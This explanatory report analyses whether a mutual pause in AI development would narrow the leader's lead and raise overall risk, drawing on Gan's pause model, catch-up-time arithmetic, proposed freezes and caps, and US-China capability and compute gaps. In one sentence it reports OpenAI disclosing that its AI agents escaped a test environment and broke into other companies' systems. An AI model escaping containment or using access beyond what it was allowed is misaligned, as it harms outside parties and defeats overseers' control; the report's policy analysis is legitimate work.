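# Would a mutual pause in AI development narrow leads and raise overall risk?

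## Why might a pause that binds everyone raise risk?

A mutual pause in AI development is an agreed stop, binding on all leading developers at once, to capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research, which aims to keep the systems under human control and hard to misuse, may continue. An open letter made the idea widely known in 2023, and it became an active issue in US politics in 2026, as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors. Supporters usually present a mutual pause as neutral between competitors, because if everyone stops at the same time and restarts at the same time, nobody should gain an advantage, and the world gets more time to prepare.

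The opposite claim is that a pause raises the risk of disaster even if every developer keeps to it. On this argument, the most advanced developer's lead narrows during the pause because those behind can still learn from what it has already done and can still buy hardware. After the pause, the narrower lead makes the race more intense, because a developer that had little hope of winning now has a real chance and the leader has more reason to fear losing. The more intense race is then less safe, either because everyone cuts testing to save weeks or because the developer that gained ground is careless.

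Each step in this argument can fail separately. A pause may leave the lead unchanged if the most advanced developer publishes nothing, loses no staff and keeps its systems secure. A narrower lead may not make anyone work harder, since companies already using all the money and chips they can get cannot speed up. It may even lead companies to race less. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a pattern in which a firm that is behind always races, but two level firms both hold back as long as their systems are not too far ahead of safety research. A harder race also need not be more dangerous if the law sets a minimum of testing that nobody can skip, or if the developer that gains ground is the more careful of the two.

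Even if all three links hold, the pause could lower overall risk, because the extra months of safety research may reduce risk more than the closer race increases it.

### Measuring a lead

The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a follower is any developer behind it. Either can be a company or, in some models, a country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, uses several separate measures of the distance between leader and follower.

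In an invented example, the leader scores 100 points for AI capability and has been gaining 5 a month, while the follower scores 70. The capability gap is the difference between their scores at one moment, here 30 points. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, here six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped and the follower did not. If the follower gained 2.5 points a month on average, that would be 12 months.

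The catch-up time is twice the calendar lag in this example because the follower is slower than the leader was. Gan suggests this might happen in practice because part of a follower's progress comes from the leader's knowledge, through publication, copying, staff moves or theft. This diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, since there is less left to learn. In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

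If both developers then pause for six months, their scores stay at 100 and 70, so the capability gap is still 30 points. The calendar lag, measured as the time since the leader passed 70 points, doubles from six months to twelve. Meanwhile, both developers keep buying chips. If the extra chips let the follower progress 50% faster, at 3.75 points a month, its catch-up time drops from 12 months to 8. The same pause therefore leaves the lead unchanged, lengthens it or shortens it, depending on the measure. Catch-up time is probably the most relevant measure for the argument about racing, because a follower deciding whether to compete cares how soon it could draw level.

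### Effort and hazard

Effort is the rate at which a developer puts money, staff or computing power into research. More effort raises the chance of making the next advance soon. A race is intense when the developers' effort is high.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month, which adds up to 12% over a year. The probability of a disaster within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the disaster can happen only once. Gan divides the hazard into the danger of using a system of a given capability and the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger from training. The danger from existing systems remains, though it falls as safety researchers learn more.

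In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. If developers do that year of research during a pause, before the dangerous stretch begins, the probability falls to roughly 40%, leaving aside the small danger during the pause itself. The race afterwards would have to multiply the hazard by about 2.8 to cancel this gain. If the safety yield, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the later hazard, were half as large, a factor of about 1.7 would be enough.

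Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the yield to match another figure in the same example, so these numbers are not forecasts. But the arithmetic does show that someone who fears a closer race has to establish that it would raise the hazard by more than the extra safety work lowers it.

### One developer stops, or all of them

When a leading company or country pauses unilaterally, while its rivals carry on, it loses ground. Gan also finds that milder one-sided restraint can backfire. In the calibration, with a follower racing at full speed, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's. A rule that temporarily keeps the newest models out of research has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader late, when systems are already very capable, which lets the follower catch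 up at the worst time.

In a mutual pause, neither side loses ground to a rival that is still advancing, and in Gan's model both sides end up better off than if they had raced. Each still has a reason to advance in secret, and such a breakout is a serious problem for any agreement. But the three-link argument is about a pause that everyone honours, so evidence that a rival would refuse to join or would cheat does not bear on it.

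### Why economists' patent races may apply

Economists have long studied this kind of rivalry as patent races, in which several firms spend money on research towards the same invention. The first to succeed takes the patent, and the others get little for their spending. In the early models, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, each firm chose only once how much to invest. In the 1980s Drew Fudenberg and co-authors, and separately Christopher Harris and John Vickers, built models in which firms watch one another's progress and respond to it. These models let them study when a small lead makes a rival give up and when a firm that has fallen behind can jump ahead.

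AI development resembles this in two ways. First, the prize for arriving first looks very large. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI company Anthropic has been advertising a total market of $30 trillion. Second, rivals can partly watch each other, because they release products that anyone can test.

Patent-race models fit AI imperfectly. A patent shuts the losers out, whereas an AI company in second place can keep selling its product. It is also unclear whether AI development has a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's AI model has none, and each firm's ongoing profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Companies also keep their strongest systems private for a while, so what rivals see is out of date. Most importantly, the older models leave out disasters that could ruin both the winner and the loser.

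### The proposals and the replies to them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, objected that competition with China has no end point, so falling behind even briefly is dangerous. If the Chinese government thought it had drawn level with the United States but expected to fall behind again, it might be tempted to move against Taiwan. This objection applies to any narrow lead, whether or not a pause causes it.

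Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to a 2023 pause for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He thinks this has changed, and that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, how much a pause improves safety depends heavily on when it happens.

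The debate over a pause resurged in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,200. Pacing means deliberately developing below maximum speed, with a full pause as the extreme case. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make pacing possible. They did not ask for a stop, according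 to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Amodei's September essay went further, with a plan in three steps:

- outside evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

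In it, Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a claim that contradicts the three-link argument.

In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The measures Amodei proposes instead include a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days and put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

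Even this milder proposal could narrow leads. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and that Amodei thinks the US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore significant compared with their leads. The leader would usually have to wait first, because it would be the first to produce a much stronger model, while a developer well behind the frontier would not have to wait at all.

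The US government has not taken up the idea of a speed limit. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its steps are voluntary. They include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these steps slows anyone down, and Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development*).

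Other US officials have rejected a pause outright because of China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Both are describing a unilateral pause, not one that China joins. A mutual pause is some way off, since the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI risks but it includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

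According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This answer accepts that pacing may shrink the lead.

Several Chinese experts read the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt at containment. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks US firms want a slowdown because Chinese models have improved fast and staying ahead has become harder. Ma does not expect the firms to slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The proposers also face suspicion in the United States. Karpf, though sympathetic to regulation, remarks that the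 company calling for restraint is the one currently winning the race.

On Ma's reading, a slowdown protects whoever is ahead, while in the three-link argument it helps whoever is behind. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a slowdown. Amodei's plan would pair pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on the copying of American models, both of which would hold a follower back even without a pause. If a pause bound every developer equally and came with no such measures, its effect on the lead would be much less obvious.

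## Does a pause that binds everyone equally shrink the lead?

A mutual pause could take three forms, which all bind developers equally on paper but affect the lead differently. In a freeze, every developer stops where it is, so a company that is behind stays behind until the agreement ends. Under a cap, no developer may go past a set level of capability, usually the leader's, but followers may catch up to it. In a proportional slowdown, every developer continues at the same fraction of its normal speed.

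### Freeze, cap and slowdown

The 2023 open letter asked for a cap on AI training at the level of GPT-4. A laboratory whose best system was weaker could have kept training up to that level for the whole six months. Only OpenAI, and any other laboratory already at that level, would have had to stop.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes them look closer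 to any common perplexity limit than they are.

A cap on pre-training perplexity may also fail to stop the leader from improving. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer points out that this measure reflects only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A leader at the limit could therefore keep improving its systems through reinforcement learning and keep part of its lead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing, partly because developers could game the measure.

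Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a more ambitious cap. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes a moving ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and rate, with the resulting systems open to everyone in the world. The forecasters think China might accept this because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the leader should prefer a freeze, which preserves its advantage. Two governments that have agreed to "pause" may therefore still disagree about whether the pause should preserve the lead or close it.

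The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives examples of the other two forms. One is a temporary freeze, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A little progress would continue, since companies could prepare training data in advance and their engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run. Another, close to a proportional slowdown, would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. If a company now uses half its computing power for capability research, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the cut would slow its capability research to about a third of its former speed.

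### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The earlier example, with the leader at 100 points and the follower six months behind at 70, can illustrate how fast a cap erodes a lead. Suppose both have been gaining 5 points a month, and the follower gets about 1 of its 5 from its own research and about 4 from diffusion.

Gan treats the follower's own research as adding a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion as closing a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap G. In the example, a is about 1 point and δ is about 13%, so diffusion adds the 4 points a month when the gap is 30 points.

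Now the leader halts at 100 and the follower carries on. The gap shrinks each month by a + δG. If the gap at the halt is G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio of diffusion to own research when the halt begins is u. Here u is about 3.9, so the natural logarithm of 1 + u is about 1.59, and dividing by 0.133 gives about 12 months.

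| Months after the halt | Follower's score | Capability gap | Follower's gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 82 | 18 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 91 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 96 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

The follower would have covered the 30 points in six months at its original speed. It takes twice as long because it has less and less left to copy and has to gain the last few points through its own slow research.

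The ratio of catch-up time to calendar lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

Gan works backwards from this ratio to estimate how much diffusion there must be. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States in raw capability and would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of 4 months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, compared with 80% for a lag of 6 months and 58% for 8 months. The model's large diffusion share is therefore inferred from two judgements, not measured, and it changes a lot when they change. If a follower six months behind could catch up in 8 months instead of 12, the same formula would put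 diffusion at about 45%.

The law implies that a cap at the leader's level, if everyone obeys it, eliminates the lead in 12 months. The lead shrinks fastest at first. In the example, half of it disappears in less than four months, and a six-month cap, the minimum in the 2023 letter, would leave only 9 of the original 30 points.

The leader could make catching up take longer by making itself harder to copy. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, Gan's rough stand-in for restrictions on hardware, raises it to 13.5.

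### A leader that slows but does not stop

If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed v while the follower races, the gap G changes each month by v − a − δG and settles at (v − a)/δ. If v is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, the gap settles at zero or above and the follower never overtakes. If v is less than a and both carry on for long enough, the follower passes the leader.

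In the example, the leader is eventually overtaken if it slows to less than about 1 point a month, a fifth of its old speed. At half a point a month, it loses the lead after about 16 months. At 2.5 points a month, it is never overtaken, but its lead shrinks from 30 points towards 11 and its catch-up time falls from 12 months towards 7, so it loses much of the time it would have to react if something went wrong.

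These figures assume steady speeds. In Gan's full model, AI systems help with AI research, so progress accelerates, and the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The leader can therefore cut capability research from half of its computing power to roughly 0.86% and still stay ahead, but at 0.5% the follower passes it after about 20 months. A leader just above the threshold has almost no margin, though. The catch-up time falls to a minimum of 4.5 months if the leader keeps 5% of its computing power in capability research, and to 2.9 months if it keeps 2.5%.

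So far, only the leader has slowed. If an agreement instead halves everyone's own research, the leader in the example gains 2.5 points a month and the follower gains half a point a month from its own research. If diffusion continues at its old rate, the resting gap falls from 30 points to 15, with half of that change happening in about five months. The calendar lag ends up back at six months, because the leader now needs six months to gain 15 points. If diffusion also slows by half, the gap stays at 30 points and the calendar lag doubles to 12 months, because the leader advances at half its old speed.

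A proportional slowdown leaves the lead unchanged only if it slows copying as much as research. Limits on computing power for research may slow copying less, because reading a rival's papers or hiring its staff needs few chips. Training on a rival's outputs needs more chips, but probably fewer than discovering the same things from scratch.

### What a freeze leaves in place

Under a freeze in Gan's model, neither side may adopt anything that would make its systems stronger. The capability gap therefore stays fixed, which looks much safer for the leader, but the time the follower would need to catch up still shrinks as both sides add chips.

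Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do with it. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that started catching up after a one-year freeze would do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start of the freeze, and four times as fast after a two-year freeze. As a rough estimate from the simple formula, doubling a in the example cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, and quadrupling it cuts the time to about 5. The last column below shows the results of Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up. The model's capability scale runs from 0, for a system that automates AI engineering, to 1, for a system that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything.

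| Months into the freeze | Capability gap | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 6 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 12 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 0.058 | 18 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 0.058 | 24 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 0.058 | 30 | 5.74 |

After two years of perfect compliance, the calendar lag is five times as long as at the start, and the catch-up time is less than half as long. The calendar lag is not much use here because it grows only through the passing of time. The capability gap shows where the developers are now, and the catch-up time shows how quickly the one behind could reach the leader's level.

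This result depends heavily on the growth in chips. If nobody added computing power during the freeze, the catch-up time would still be 12 months when it ended. Gan takes the growth as given, but concedes that a pause could change the incentive to invest. Companies that could not train new models might buy fewer chips, although they would still have customers to serve. The AI Futures Project also worries about the build-up, because computing power that an international agreement keeps away from capability research could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. It calls this computing power "dry tinder"; economists and AI researchers usually call it a compute overhang. The overhang can be large: in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path exactly with an eighth of its computing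 power instead of half.

Catch-up time also depends on why the follower is behind. The 12-month figure is for a follower that relies largely on the leader's ideas. Gan also considers one that is six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research. It would need 6 months to catch up at the start of a freeze, about 3.3 after a year and 1.7 after two. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4, 2.4 and 1.2 months. Rival laboratories in the same country, with similar budgets, are probably closer to this case than to the main one. For them, a freeze preserves a lead that the follower could erase in weeks.

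The starting values are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project. The takeoff is the time a leader needs at full speed to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale. The forecasters gave the 18 months "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about it. When Gan ran the model with a 36-month takeoff, the catch-up time after two years of freeze was 5.80 months instead of 5.74, so the pattern does not depend on a fast takeoff, though it does depend on the assumed growth in computing power.

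A shorter catch-up time doesn't necessarily mean a narrower lead, because it assumes that the leader stays still, whereas after an honest freeze the leader and follower restart at the same moment. In one case Gan gives, a follower secretly advances from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits the whole time, and the follower passes the frozen leader. The leader still reaches the end of the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy and its own research is much slower. The shorter catch-up time therefore matters most when somebody cheats, which is why Gan uses it to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. It would also matter if the leader had to stop again after the restart, for example because of an accident. It is less useful than it first appears to a follower deciding whether an ordinary race is worth running.

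### If progress speeds itself up

The baseline so far has been the lead on the day the pause began, but a leader might reasonably use the lead it would have had without a pause. If AI systems speed up AI research, that lead would be much larger, because the developer with the best system gets the most help.

There is some evidence of acceleration. Pachocki published a graph of how well OpenAI's models predict text, which Larsen and colleagues say shows remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. In Gan's calibration, a system at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as one at the beginning with the same computing power. The leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only 3 to cover the second.

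Solving Gan's equations month by month for a race with no pause gives a capability gap that grows from 0.058 to about 0.19 after a year and about 0.64 when the leader finishes. Over the same race, the calendar lag falls from six months to about five. The gap grows even as the lag shrinks because most of the progress happens in the last five months before the leader finishes. Gan reports that the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months in this race, but that an 18-month freeze would bring it down to 7.1.

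A freeze hurts the leader even though no rival catches up, because it stops the leader from turning a small lead into a very large one. Whether that counts as shrinking the lead is partly a matter of definition, but a government that expects to win an accelerating race will see it as a loss, even if the gap is the same at the restart as it was before the freeze.

In Gan's model, a freeze only postpones the widening of the lead, which goes further after the restart than it would have without the freeze. After a year's freeze, the leader needs about 11 months for the takeoff instead of 18, because it has so much more computing power. By the same equations, the follower is at about 0.28 on the capability scale when the leader finishes, compared with about 0.36 without the freeze. The follower ends up further behind because in the model extra chips speed up research, which the leader relies on,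 but not diffusion, which the follower depends on.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions that a real freeze might break. The first is that a follower can close only a fixed share of the gap each month, however many chips it has. Extra computing power might well help it copy faster. The second is that a follower learns nothing useful during the freeze. Its researchers could spend the year studying the leader's published work and released systems, plan what they would do differently, and apply all of it at the restart. The freeze would then work partly like a cap. It favours the follower more the longer it lasts and the more the leader has already revealed.

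Theft could also undo the advantage that a leader expects from racing. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from being able to protect their systems against a determined state, so if the United States raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it right afterwards. Its forecasters think that a country which slowed its research while sprinting to improve security could end up with a larger lead at the highest levels of capability, even though slowing down early would, at first sight, reduce the American lead. They were writing about the United States slowing down alone. A freeze that also bound China would give the leader the same time to improve its security without a rival gaining on it.

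## How large are the leads now, and what would keep closing them?

The six-month lead in Gan's model is close to the gap testers now measure between the best American and Chinese AI models. The leading American companies are closer together than that and have overtaken one another within weeks.

### The American companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On March 31, 2025, Google DeepMind took first place from OpenAI with about 145 points, and OpenAI took it back sixteen days later with 147. At 14 points a year, a two-point gap is about two months of progress. The margins of error on the two scores overlapped, so the gap is uncertain.

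In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the index after only one day of testing, above every model from Google, Meta and xAI.

New releases can also change leads suddenly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, did not complete that range either, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).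 But the two OpenAI models that solved it are newer than Mythos 5, so the comparison does not show how large OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is at any one moment.

### The United States and China

Testers usually express the American lead over China as a length of time. Epoch AI does this with its index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a study of a leading Chinese model.

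Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. AISI compares their hacking ability, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares their scores on Epoch's general index. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American models.

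| Period | What the testers compared | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | US and Chinese models, general index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| October 2025 | Closed and open-weight models, general index | 3 | Edwards and Emberson |
| January to May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, general index | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
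| April 2026 | US frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | about 8 | NIST |
| July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |

The lag has probably narrowed a little since early 2025, shrinking for hacking but growing slightly on the general index. It has not clearly changed since the summer. AISI concludes that the gap in hacking has broadly held, because Moonshot's October model matched Claude Mythos 5. In November, the writer Dan Wang put the overall American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But more Chinese companies are now near the frontier. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* already described growing depth in China's AI sector.

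Percentage gaps have fallen much faster. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg's research arm that Chinese models trailed American ones by 10% to 15% on average over the year before, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. But a percentage gap is a difference in test scores, and scores bunch together when both models get most answers right, even if one is months ahead. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026, the month CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it eight months behind.

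Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the choice of test, as the reaction to Kimi K3 shows. On July 17, the day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself listed. Six days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest American models at hacking. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

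Even with a good index, a gap in points is hard to convert into months. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models were 8 points behind closed ones on average. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, but they measured a lag of four months, probably because the best models improved faster than the trend in early 2026.

All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. AISI notes that Claude Mythos 5, the model it used for comparison in June, is not Anthropic's most capable. The American lead is therefore probably longer than the measured one, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Every figure in the table is a calendar lag, so none measures the catch-up time.

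### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is far larger than the lead in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts the computing lead at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, or about six to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one.

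The gap between individual sites is even larger. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia can use, and from that how many chips it probably holds (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

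China has a ninth of America's computing power but is only about half a year behind, partly because training a leading model takes a small share of a company's chips. RAND points out that American companies used only a fraction of theirs for it. China's shortage hurts more in running many experiments or serving many users. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory, and judges that it could match the leading American training runs. But the American benchmark it used was a cluster of about 100,000 chips, and Colossus 2 is now more than ten times as large.

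China is constrained mainly by a shortage of chips, and less by buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the United States and over 24 in China, so the United States has little more than twice as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. The American advantage therefore depends heavily on export controls. CFR, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

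### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that it can, because its lead of several years in computing power matters more than its lead of a few months in research. The slowdown Parrack has in mind could cap the computing power used for research while letting companies keep selling AI services.

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, the same rule that Gan uses. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, and afterwards match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips.

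Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as many as China. Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

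How much of its lead a company would lose by slowing down alone depends on the size of the cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 64% to 19%. If an American company did this alone, and a Chinese rival with 3.5 times fewer chips kept its share at 64%, the two would have almost the same computing power for research. At 15%, the American company would have about a fifth less than its rival. It would have lost its whole advantage in research speed, and the rival would still be copying its work. A mutual slowdown would hurt the leader much less, because if both sides cut by the same fraction, the American company would keep its 1.9-fold advantage in research speed.

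Parrack's argument carries over to a mutual pause only if both sides can keep and add chips, export controls stay in force, and companies can go on serving customers. Any limit on research must also be set as a share of each developer's computing power. If every developer could use only the same number of chips for research, the American advantage in research speed would disappear, though the advantage in running AI services would survive. In a complete freeze, extra chips would not help capability research until the restart. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers a slower pace for that reason.

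Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project and, by the square-root rule, would do research only about 1.3 times as fast. That advantage is small if the Chinese project can also copy from all five.

The terms that would make a pause acceptable to the United States are also the ones China has most reason to reject. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A deal that China accepted more willingly would probably limit American chips or relax the export controls, and either would weaken Parrack's case.

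### Routes by which followers would still catch up

A ban on capability research would directly forbid only one of the main routes by which laggards catch up, training on a rival's outputs. Negotiators could add a ban on new open-weight releases. The other routes need separate measures, and the evidence on how much each one matters is uneven.

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open-weight releases mainly help developers further back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, gives anyone with enough chips roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had in June. An agreement could stop the next release, but AISI points out that nobody can recall a model once it is released, so every developer could still study and run the best models already published during a long pause.

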